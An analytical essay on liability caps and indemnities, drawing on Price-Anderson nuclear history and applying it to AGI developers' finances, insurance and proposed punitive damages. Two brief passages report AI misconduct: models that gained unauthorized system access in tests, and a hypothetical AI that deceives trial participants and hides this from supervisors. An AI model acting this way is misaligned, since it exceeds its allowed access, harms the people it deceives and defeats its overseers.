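In practice, the government may need the operator as much as the operator needs the government. In November 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity." The ban left existing contracts in place and ended in March 2014. The government could easily buy fuel from other companies, but it would have much more trouble replacing the only contractor able to finish an urgent military project, and the contractor would know this. Officials who had chosen and supervised the contractor would also have a reason to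 keep an accident quiet, because they might share the blame.

The Department of Energy can fine the nuclear contractors it indemnifies, and a large enough fine could replace the lost threat of damages. Suppose a government promises to pay victims the full $100 billion after an accident, but also passes a law fining the operator $5 billion. The firm with $5 billion then has as much to lose as it did before the indemnity, so it takes just as much care. The victims are paid in full, and the fine covers a twentieth of the state's bill.

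The fine deters the firm only if the firm expects the government to collect it. A government usually offers an indemnity because it wants the work to continue, and a $5 billion fine would put the firm out of business. After an accident, officials would therefore be tempted to reduce the fine. Damages are harder to waive because the claims belong to the victims, whose only stake in the operator's survival is its ability to pay them.

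## What the nuclear liability limit shows

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what American nuclear power companies owe for an accident, so it offers almost seventy years of evidence on limited liability for catastrophes. The owners of commercial reactors now pay for their own coverage, unlike the Energy Department's contractors, whom the government indemnifies in full.

### Who would pay for a reactor accident

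Reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each owner buys $500 million of insurance per site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a surcharge. Insurance and shared payments total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. If damages were higher, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims and where to find the money.

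A company with one reactor would pay only a small share of the bill for a $10 billion accident at its plant. Insurers would pay $500 million, and the country's reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The company whose plant failed would pay $100 million, the same as a careful company with one reactor elsewhere in the country. It could spread the payment over about four years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

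If the accident did $100 billion of damage, the same company would owe $166 million, even if it was worth $5 billion. In the earlier illustration, a firm with less than $1 billion to lose spends nothing on care. So if a one-reactor company's only concern were paying damages, Price-Anderson would leave it with almost no reason to be careful. For that company, Price-Anderson works much like an indemnity from its competitors.

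In 1957 the government carried most of the cost. The middle column of the table comes from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

| Source of money for one accident | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| Later payments by all reactor owners | None | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
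| Federal government | $500 million | $105 million | Nothing promised |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

Reactors below 100 megawatts are still covered by the older arrangement. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damages above that up to $560 million.

### Why companies would not build without cover

When Congress was preparing to open nuclear power to private companies in 1954, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that damages from one accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurer. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers formed pools and offered about $60 million of cover per plant, when they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million.

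The utilities' behavior before Congress limited their liability suggests that firms do not ignore damages they could never pay. At a congressional seminar in March 1956, the head of New York's Consolidated Edison said his company would build its reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. Congress gave them $500 million of indemnity on top of the private insurance, a figure a congressional staff director had picked because it was halfway between zero and a billion. It also capped liability at the sum of the two.

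One explanation is that the suppliers had a lot to lose. General Electric, which was the first to raise the problem with Congress, would have risked a large and varied business to sell a few reactors. The *Michigan Law Review*'s *Atomic Energy* explains that the indemnity protected suppliers too, since it covered the licensee and "any other person who may be liable." Shavell's model predicts that a rich supplier will worry about liability, so General Electric's behavior is weak evidence about firms with few assets.

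But wealth doesn't explain everything. Westinghouse, another big supplier, was content in 1955 to let the insurers study the problem further. That same year Consolidated Edison told Congress that a large company could assume substantial risks, but that smaller ones might not go ahead. Shavell's model would suggest the opposite, because a smaller company has less to lose.

Liability might also have deterred companies from building reactors without making them run reactors much more carefully. A utility in the 1950s could burn coal instead. Suppose a utility worth $1 billion would earn $1 million a year more from a reactor than from a coal plant. After taking every precaution it thinks worthwhile, it still sees a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accident that would ruin it. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so it builds the coal plant. With an indemnity, it would build the reactor. General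 Electric's research director made a similar point to Congress. He said that careful design could make a serious accident less likely but could never rule one out, and the industry wanted insurance for the remaining risk.

This is only a partial defense of the view that liability barely affects care. The possible $1 billion loss that stops the utility from building would also give it a reason to be careful if it did build. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of ruin from 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 would save a utility without indemnity $2 million a year in expected losses, but would save an indemnified one nothing in damages. The threat of liability could stop construction but hardly affect care only if the utility thought no affordable precaution would reduce the danger much.

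Lenders now want protection as well. In 2026 Japanese lenders held up a $40 billion plan to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared having to pay for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had told them they would not be liable, but had not put the promise in legal form. Lenders may have wanted protection in the 1950s too, since they lose money if a utility goes bankrupt, but there is less evidence that they drove the demand then. Utilities and manufacturers did most of the asking, and insurers mainly wanted the government to stay out of their business.

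The companies had a reason to exaggerate their need for indemnity, because a cheap indemnity is worth asking for even if they would build without it. Consolidated Edison planned in 1955 to go ahead without cover, and did not refuse to load fuel until members of Congress had introduced bills to provide it. Representative Chet Holifield complained that companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power were suddenly "a little coy." Cover did not persuade every company to build. According to EBSCO's account of the period, private companies still thought reactors too expensive after the Act passed.

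Still, the companies kept asking for financial protection. In the 1980s the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the industry was unwilling to accept the risk of an accident without it. Even allowing for some bluffing, this is evidence against the view that firms ignore damages they cannot pay. It is much harder to say how carefully the companies would have run their plants without this protection, because no large American power reactor has operated without it.

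### What the protection is worth, and why that does not measure care

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated how much more nuclear plant owners would pay for insurance if their liability had no limit. They assumed that accident damages follow a log-logistic curve, in which very large losses are rare but possible. They fitted the curve to the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and to the official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the part of the curve above the liability limit to calculate the expected damage owners would not have to pay for.

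The liability limit gave nuclear operators an estimated subsidy of $60 million a year for each reactor when the limit was $560 million. The estimate fell to $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly treated the policies as covering only accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. Insurers would pay for the first $160 million of damage from any accident. Because the same premium also had to cover part of the damage from larger accidents, accidents must be less likely than Dubin and Rothwell had inferred.

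The corrected curve has to meet two conditions, which the same economists set out in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000). With damage q in millions of dollars, they are:

- E[min(q, 160)] = 0.28, meaning that insurers expect to pay $280,000 a year per reactor
- P(q ≥ 10,000) = 0.0000008, meaning that an accident costing $10 billion or more has a yearly chance of 8 in 10 million

On this basis the subsidy was $13.3 million a year per reactor before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

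In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (2002), Heyes warned against trusting either set of numbers because the method assumes insurers know the true chance of an accident of every size. He argued that nobody does. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, even the bottom of that range is about $40 million a year, or 17 times his corrected estimate.

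This criticism of the insurers may be a little harsh. Trout cites a 1981 study which found that their premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But core damage often harms few people outside the plant, and an insurer that pays only the first $160 million has little reason to work out whether the worst accident would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

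Knowing the exact size of the subsidy would not be enough to work out how much care the limit removed. Suppose an owner escapes $2.3 million a year in expected damages. If spending another $500,000 a year on maintenance would halve the risk, a fully liable owner would spend it, so the limit has made the plant less safe. If no affordable precaution would reduce the risk, the limit has not made the plant less safe, even though the subsidy is the same. In the notation used earlier, if C is the most the owner can be made to pay, the subsidy is p(x)(L − C), which depends on how likely an accident is. The limit reduces the owner's reward for another dollar of care by −p′(x)(L − C), which depends on how much that dollar lowers the probability of an accident.

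An indemnity can therefore be a small subsidy and still greatly reduce safety. In the illustration, a full indemnity is worth only $26 million a year to the firm with $5 billion but adds $800 million a year to the expected harm.

The estimates also assume that, without the limit, owners would insure against all damage, which few would do voluntarily. Rothwell himself later made this objection, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "Subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He argued that without the Act, a company would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt after an accident that exceeded its coverage, so victims would probably receive less than they do now. The Act therefore removed less of a company's potential loss than the estimates assume.

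### What Three Mile Island cost its owner

Price-Anderson limits what owners owe the public, but not what they lose if an accident destroys their own plant. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of the plant was far larger than the public's claims. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, out of $140 million available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They paid evacuated families' living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses.

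The ruined reactor had cost about $700 million and had been in commercial service for three months. Cleaning it up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. Together, the reactor and the clean-up cost more than twenty times what the insurers paid on the public's claims. The NRC also kept the undamaged reactor next door shut until 1985. Insurers, customers, other utilities and governments paid for much of the clean-up, but the owner's shareholders still went years without a dividend.

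A year before the Three Mile Island accident, the Supreme Court upheld the liability limit in the Duke Power case. A lower court had found that the limit encouraged irresponsibility. The justices disagreed, partly because the licensing process was strict and partly because a utility would itself suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident, as the utility at Three Mile Island later did.

That loss gives an owner a good reason to prevent a meltdown, but far less than the possible harm to the public would justify. In the illustration, a firm with $1.7 billion to lose spends about $5 million a year on care, when the efficient amount is $46 million.

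It also gives the owner little reason to limit the damage once a meltdown has started. By then the plant is probably lost, and keeping the radiation in mainly protects other people. Heyes and Liston-Heyes note that once damages pass the limit, further damage doesn't increase the operator's liability.

Officials faced a similar problem in 1955 while writing rules for companies that held nuclear material. Harold Price, who ran the licensing work, wanted to leave out detailed security requirements because the companies would protect something "more valuable than gold." Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that an enemy could collect enough material to make a weapon. A company has a reason to spend up to the value of its property on guarding it, but that value could be far less than the harm a thief could do with the property. The commission still left out the detailed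 requirements.

### Owners start watching one another

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that some owners could not afford to clean up their own sites, and it now requires them to carry $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance for each site. Only one company sells this insurance, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the plant owners own. If one member wrecks its reactor, the others help pay for it.

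NEIL insures only companies that belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the accident. INPO inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements, and NEIL uses the results in setting premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but Trout recounts that when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

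Owners also have reason to support this because they share the payments for public damages. A $10 billion accident anywhere in the country would cost a company with 20 reactors $2 billion, however well it ran them. It cannot reduce that risk much by improving its own plants, but it can press the worst-run companies to improve theirs.

But the timing suggests that shared payments did not create this system. Congress introduced them in 1975, and Trout notes that owners did not begin to police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. The payments were also small at first, at only $5 million per reactor in 1978. Congress did not raise the overall limit into the billions until 1988, about nine years after the industry founded INPO. Fear for the industry's reputation and fear of tougher regulation seem to have mattered more at the start. The larger payments may have helped to keep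 the system going.

Owners who depend on one another's reputations also have a reason to keep one another's secrets. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. The shared interest that leads companies to inspect one another can also keep the public from learning what the inspectors know.

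### What regulation makes it impossible to tell

Federal officials have reviewed the safety of private power reactors since before the first one opened. In 1955 the insurance executives who studied the risk for the government said that strict safety standards were "absolutely necessary" if anyone was to insure reactors. Every large American plant has always run under both close regulation and the liability limit, so nobody can separate their effects by comparing plants.

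Reactor owners had to meet federal standards to get a license. Their main voluntary effort, INPO, began 22 years after Congress passed the liability limit, in response to an accident. This history undermines a claim in *Catastrophic Liability* that Price-Anderson shows how liability caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily.

The industry's safety record cannot settle the question either. No American nuclear accident has yet done enough damage to the public to use up the first layer of insurance. But 95 reactors running for 50 years amount to only 4,750 reactor-years. If the chance of a $10 billion accident is 8 in 10 million per reactor-year, there was about a 0.4 percent chance of one in that time. If the liability limit had made such accidents five times more likely, the chance would still have been only about 2 percent, and the safety record would probably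 look the same.

The economist Ralph Winter faced this problem as an expert witness in a Canadian court case over a similar limit. He testified that accidents were more likely because operators were liable for only a few cents of each dollar of possible damage. Asked how much more likely, he said he could not tell whether the increase was 13 percent or 35 percent, and doubted that anyone could. He took an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that the company weighed the cost of safety improvements and looked for alternatives to paying for them. If he was right, regulation had left the company some choices about safety, which the liability limit could have affected.

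At most, we can infer that an industry can operate for decades with limited liability and without a catastrophe when its regulator is strict and an accident would destroy its own expensive plants. An operator that lacked either restraint would be in a very different position.

In 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. Congress has meanwhile extended Price-Anderson to 2065. If the new rules leave more decisions to reactor owners, maintenance records and near misses may show how careful owners are with less government control.

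## Whether AGI developers could pay for a catastrophe

The companies trying to build AGI are far richer than the $5 billion firm in the earlier illustration, so whether they are judgment-proof depends on how much damage an accident does. The leading ones could all pay $1 billion, and most could pay $20 billion, about the most that insurers would cover for one company. Damage like Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion would be much harder to pay for, and no company could cover a loss like the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

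### What the developers own and owe

The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports the main figures. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports collected in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). SpaceX now owns Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's start-up xAI. SpaceX's cash figure comes from its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), and its AI revenue figure from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are Trout's and date from mid-2025.

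| Developer | Cash or net assets | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, before its share sale | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Cash not published | About $35 billion expected for 2026 |
| SpaceX (Grok) | $51 billion in cash | $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Hundreds of billions a year each |

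Anthropic has more money since its November share sale, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) and more than $100 billion according to Dina. Some of that money was due to go to existing shareholders who planned to sell shares, but if most of it went to the company, Anthropic has around $200 billion.

Anthropic has also signed $630 billion in contracts for computing power, by Tully's count, and it cannot cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, even if it never uses the computers. Other readers of the prospectus put the total higher, at $750 billion (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) and about $800 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

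OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It therefore depends on investors to keep operating even if nothing goes wrong.

### Claims of $1 billion and $20 billion

A $1 billion claim would equal about eight days of OpenAI's current cash burn, but smaller developers might not survive one. Trout puts Cohere's yearly revenue in mid-2025 at about $100 million and Mistral's at about $30 million.

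Known AI accidents have mostly been far smaller than this. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. If such an incident led to a lawsuit, a large developer could pay the damages in full.

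In December 2025, Trout asked which AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill. He chose that figure because it is roughly the limit of commercial insurance, and he took no position on how much damage AI might do. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits of a few billion dollars, and he found no company with more than about $20 billion in total coverage.

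Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay. Many start-ups could not, although he thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might respond to a large liability by putting in more money or by trying to get out. He judged xAI more likely to be able to pay, partly because Musk was backing it. But limited liability would have protected Musk's own fortune, so victims would have received any of it only if he had chosen to pay.

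Trout's employer, which insures AI risks, could gain from the compulsory insurance he recommends, though it did not fund the research. A bigger problem is that his figures for companies' finances are from mid-2025. He put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion and its yearly revenue at about $2 billion. Anthropic and SpaceX could each now pay $20 billion out of cash. Trout expected start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic seems to be in the second group, at least for claims of this size.

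It is still hard to say whether OpenAI could pay for a catastrophe. It has been trying to close a $20 billion funding round, and Dina reports that it has had to give investors more time. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A $20 billion judgment would use up the whole round, and OpenAI would then have to raise another $20 billion to cover its ordinary losses.

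### A bill the size of Hurricane Katrina

Friedman wrote in October 2025 that probably no AI firm could pay for damage on the scale of Katrina or the pandemic. He is clearly right about the pandemic, which cost more than eleven times Anthropic's current market value. He may no longer be right about Katrina, which caused $125 billion in damage. Alphabet or Microsoft could probably pay that much by borrowing and selling assets, and Anthropic appears to have enough cash.

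But paying might ruin Anthropic. If it had $200 billion and paid victims $125 billion, it would have $75 billion left and still owe its computing suppliers $441 billion over the coming years. It could pay them only if customers kept buying, and Mills notes that customers can cut back quickly. Anthropic also warned investors that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements, make debts due early and threaten its access to the computers it runs on.

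If the company went bankrupt before paying the victims, the suppliers would share the money with them. Suppose the suppliers rented half of the unwanted capacity to someone else and claimed about $220 billion for the rest. Adding the victims' $125 billion brings the claims to $345 billion, against $200 billion in cash. Victims would collect about 58 cents on the dollar, or $72 billion.

New York's cab owners could borrow against their medallions and keep the money. Anthropic's contracts are for computing power, so its shareholders have not taken anything out of the company. The contracts reduce what victims could collect, but not what the shareholders could lose. A developer can therefore have a lot at stake even if it could pay victims little.

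### Why a trillion-dollar valuation is not a trillion dollars

A company can pay damages only with money it has or can borrow or raise from investors after the accident. Anthropic's shares are worth about $1.4 trillion, enough on paper to pay for Hurricane Katrina's damage eleven times, and OpenAI's current funding round would value it at $1.25 trillion. But these sums are investors' estimates of future profits.

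Suppose Anthropic needed $100 billion from new investors to pay the victims of an accident. If its business were still worth $1.4 trillion, those investors would want about 7 percent of the company in return. If the accident had cut the value of the business to $140 billion, they would want about 71 percent. If the business were worth less than $100 billion, nobody would put in the money, because even the whole company would not be enough to repay them.

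A fall that large is possible because much of an AI developer's value could disappear. Trout notes that start-ups own mostly software, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell after a bankruptcy. Trout also notes that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. A developer's most valuable asset might also be the model that caused the catastrophe, which few buyers would want and a government might not let them run.

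An AGI developer's valuation can change by more than the cost of Hurricane Katrina even without an accident. In late October 2026, investors expected Anthropic to list at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. It listed at $1.5 trillion in November and had lost $100 billion of that by early December. OpenAI has struggled to raise a sum worth less than 2 percent of its supposed value.

Companies with businesses outside AI are better able to pay. An AI disaster would give few people a reason to stop using Google's search engine or SpaceX's satellite internet service, so those businesses would keep earning money that victims could claim. The same disaster would probably wipe out much of OpenAI's value.

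An indemnity would protect little of OpenAI's value in that case, but it could save Alphabet hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. Indemnifying a rich company with many businesses might therefore reduce safety more than indemnifying a start-up, even though the rich company is better able to pay. This assumes that the parent company would be liable, which it might not be if it kept its AI work in a separate subsidiary.

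### What insurance adds

Insurance can make up for a firm's lack of assets, but probably not in a catastrophe. In 2025 Trout found that developers' existing policies would probably cover most of the harms AI had caused so far, such as false statements by chatbots. But they almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limited what the insurer would pay for any one mistake. If that limit were $5 million, the insurer would pay no more than that for an error that led to 50 lawsuits.

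Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself. Trout notes that Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has new wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. When a policy does not mention AI, courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favor, which gives insurers another reason to exclude AI explicitly.

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The worry about capacity is reasonable. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and they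 need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure.

These exclusions matter most to small developers. A $20 billion policy would add little to what Alphabet could pay, but it would greatly increase what victims could collect from Cohere. Losing cover for ordinary AI accidents gives a developer more reason to prevent them, because it has to pay for them itself. But if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, losing cover for it barely changes what the developer stands to lose and leaves victims with less money.

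### Lack of money or the race

After running his $20 billion test, Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main reason frontier AI companies take too little care. This surprised him, because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

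He thinks the race for market share matters more. In mid-2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, which made sense only if they expected it to win a large part of an enormous market. The multiple has since fallen to about 36, based on expected 2026 revenue, but the same reasoning applies. In such a race, companies will pay for safety work that also makes the product easier to sell, such as getting a model to invent fewer facts. Work to prevent a disaster that may never happen does not win customers, and if a company publishes its results, competitors benefit for free.

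Founders' beliefs make the race more intense. Several have said that AGI could transform or destroy civilization, and a person who believes that the winner will shape humanity's future may not be much deterred by a lawsuit. Trout expects founders to be overconfident, which seems at odds with some of their public statements. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. But a founder can be pessimistic about AI in general and still be too sure that their own company is more careful than the others.

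Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to Trout's account. The company acknowledged that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that delaying a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company from shareholders' lawsuits, so they tend to include every risk they can think of. Still, an established company would not normally tell investors that being careful might hurt its business unless that was a real possibility.

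Weil and Friedman give more weight to inability to pay. In Trout's reading, Weil considers it the industry's main problem. Friedman lists it first among three causes of underinvestment in safety, followed by the AI race and regulators' difficulty keeping up.

Trout's evidence shows that companies do too little about safety, but it does not settle the disagreement, because Shavell's model predicts the same of firms that cannot pay. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and that OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

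Comparing rich and poor companies would be a better test. If lack of money were the main cause of carelessness, Google and Meta should be noticeably more careful than start-ups. The reports Trout cites include complaints about both Google and Meta, which favors his view. But even Google could not pay for a pandemic, so it too might neglect the worst risks.

Trout and Friedman disagree partly about the size of the accident. Trout asks whether $20 billion of insurance would change much, while Friedman considers damage that could run to trillions. Anthropic's market value is about 9 percent of what the pandemic cost the United States, not much more than the 5 percent that the firm with $5 billion could pay toward its $100 billion accident.

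The earlier illustration shows how these causes combine. Suppose the race makes every precaution ten times as costly, because each one also delays a release. The threshold for taking any care is then $10 billion, so the firm with $5 billion takes none. But a firm that could pay the full $100 billion still spends about $230 million a year on precautions, which keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Indemnifying this firm would make a catastrophe ten times as likely.

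Suppose its founder also believes the danger is a tenth of what it really is. The threshold rises to $100 billion, and even the firm that could pay for all the damage takes no care. An indemnity would then not reduce safety, but only because liability had already stopped deterring the firm for reasons unrelated to its ability to pay. Nobody has measured how strongly the race and overconfidence affect real developers.

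### A contractor that owns very little

This assumes that the developer runs the project with its own money. In a government AGI project, the state might own the data centers, chips and models, and pay a company to run them. The US nuclear weapons laboratories work this way. Triad, a company set up by the University of California, Texas A&M and the research organization Battelle, runs Los Alamos. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. If a government took over a developer's computers and hired its staff to operate them, the arrangement might be similar.

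Such a contractor could be far more judgment-proof than its parent. Suppose the project costs $20 billion a year and the contractor earns a fee of 2 percent, or $400 million, which it passes on to its parent at the end of each year. The contractor would never have more than $400 million of its own, so a $1 billion accident would bankrupt it even if the parent had $200 billion in the bank.

Victims might try to sue the parent. If courts followed the *Bestfoods* ruling on pollution, the parent's liability would depend on whether it had run the project itself. A parent that only collected the fee would probably not be liable, but one whose own engineers decided how to train and test the models might be. The government could also ask the parent for a guarantee. A promise that the work will be done would protect the government, but the guarantee would help victims only if it also covered their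 claims.

The contractor could lose more than its cash, because the government could cancel the contract. If the contract had five years to run, the contractor would lose $2 billion in future fees as well as its $400 million in cash. In the illustration, a firm with $2.4 billion at stake has a 0.42 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. An indemnity would raise that chance to 0.5 percent, because it would protect the cash but not the future fees. If the parent ran the project itself and had the full $100 billion at stake, the chance would be 0.01 percent.

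In this example, putting the project in a company with few assets makes a catastrophe about 42 times more likely, and the indemnity then raises that likelihood by about another fifth. The argument that an indemnity reduces safety only slightly is most convincing for a contractor like this. But a government that used it to justify the indemnity would be relying on a weakness it had helped create by accepting such a contractor.

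The calculation overstates the danger in one respect. Governments often reimburse such a contractor's costs, in which case it would save nothing by buying cheaper safety equipment. It might still skimp on things the government does not pay for separately, such as managers' attention, or on tests that would delay a milestone and reduce its fee.

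## Rules that would make operators pay before a catastrophe

An indemnity can remove only as much deterrence as liability provides, so how much it reduces safety depends on the law it replaces. In the earlier illustration, indemnifying the firm with $1 billion does no harm, because the firm already spends nothing on care. But suppose a new law made the same firm bear the whole risk it creates, so it spent $46 million a year on care and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.01 percent. The indemnity would then make a catastrophe a hundred times more likely and add $990 million a year to the expected harm.

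A government that indemnifies a firm because liability does not deter it may be giving up a chance to make liability an effective deterrent. Most proposals for doing that would charge the firm before a catastrophe, while it can still pay.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that courts should charge developers for catastrophic risk when their systems cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation would come to $10 million.

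Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The developer could never pay for that catastrophe, but the catastrophe's expected cost was $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion to the award as punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. Each victim would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

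Some injuries are better evidence of catastrophic risk than others, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* offers a formula for dividing up the charge. The formula multiplies the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for by the victim's share of the harm the developer can pay for. It then adjusts the result for how closely the victim's kind of injury is linked to catastrophic risk, compared with the average injury. The link is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk by only a tenth.

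Suppose a system creates $200 million of expected catastrophic harm and causes $50 million of ordinary harm, half by deceiving people and half through billing errors. The link is 1 for deception and 0.2 for billing errors, so the average is 0.6. The developer would pay punitive damages of $167 million, shared among the people the system deceived, and $33 million, shared among the customers with wrong bills, so it would have much more reason to stop the deception than to fix the billing errors.

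Accurate awards of this kind would solve the problem in Shavell's model if developers expected them. The firm with $5 billion would pay in advance for the $95 billion of harm it could not pay for afterward, and would spend the efficient $46 million a year on care.

Current law makes such awards unlikely. It requires malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, they are 200 times the compensation. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil said that courts probably would not make the change. He is more hopeful about legislatures, which can also announce the rule before anyone is hurt.

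Trout doubts the awards would work even if they were legal. Juries would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, and their estimates would vary widely. A developer might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that inconsistent awards can still deter, as long as juries do not consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds that regulators also have to estimate these risks, and must do so before a failure has provided evidence about the system.

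The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of dangerous features. Damages would rise by a fixed formula for each feature a system has. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and that many of the features are matters of degree. A checklist would make awards more predictable, but it would give developers a reason to avoid the listed features instead of reducing the danger.

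### Fewer warnings or less risk?

Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before the catastrophe, or at least on developers expecting them. His formula divides the charge by the ordinary harm the developer could expect to cause, so rarer accidents carry larger charges. The firm with $5 billion creates about $190 million a year of expected harm that it could not pay for. If it has one smaller accident a year, the charge for each is $190 million, but if it has one every fifty years, the charge is $9.5 billion, which is more than the firm can pay.

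Courts might instead spread the charge over the harm that actually happened, as in the clinical trial. The developer would then pay too little if accidents were rare. If the trial had only a 50 percent chance of leading to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for a $2 billion risk.

A developer can also make warning accidents rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. It might train its model never to deceive patients in clinical trials, but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil accepts that this could happen, but his formula gives some protection. A developer that halved its ordinary accidents but not the catastrophic risk would owe the same total punitive damages, spread over fewer victims. If it eliminated ordinary accidents, however, it would owe nothing.

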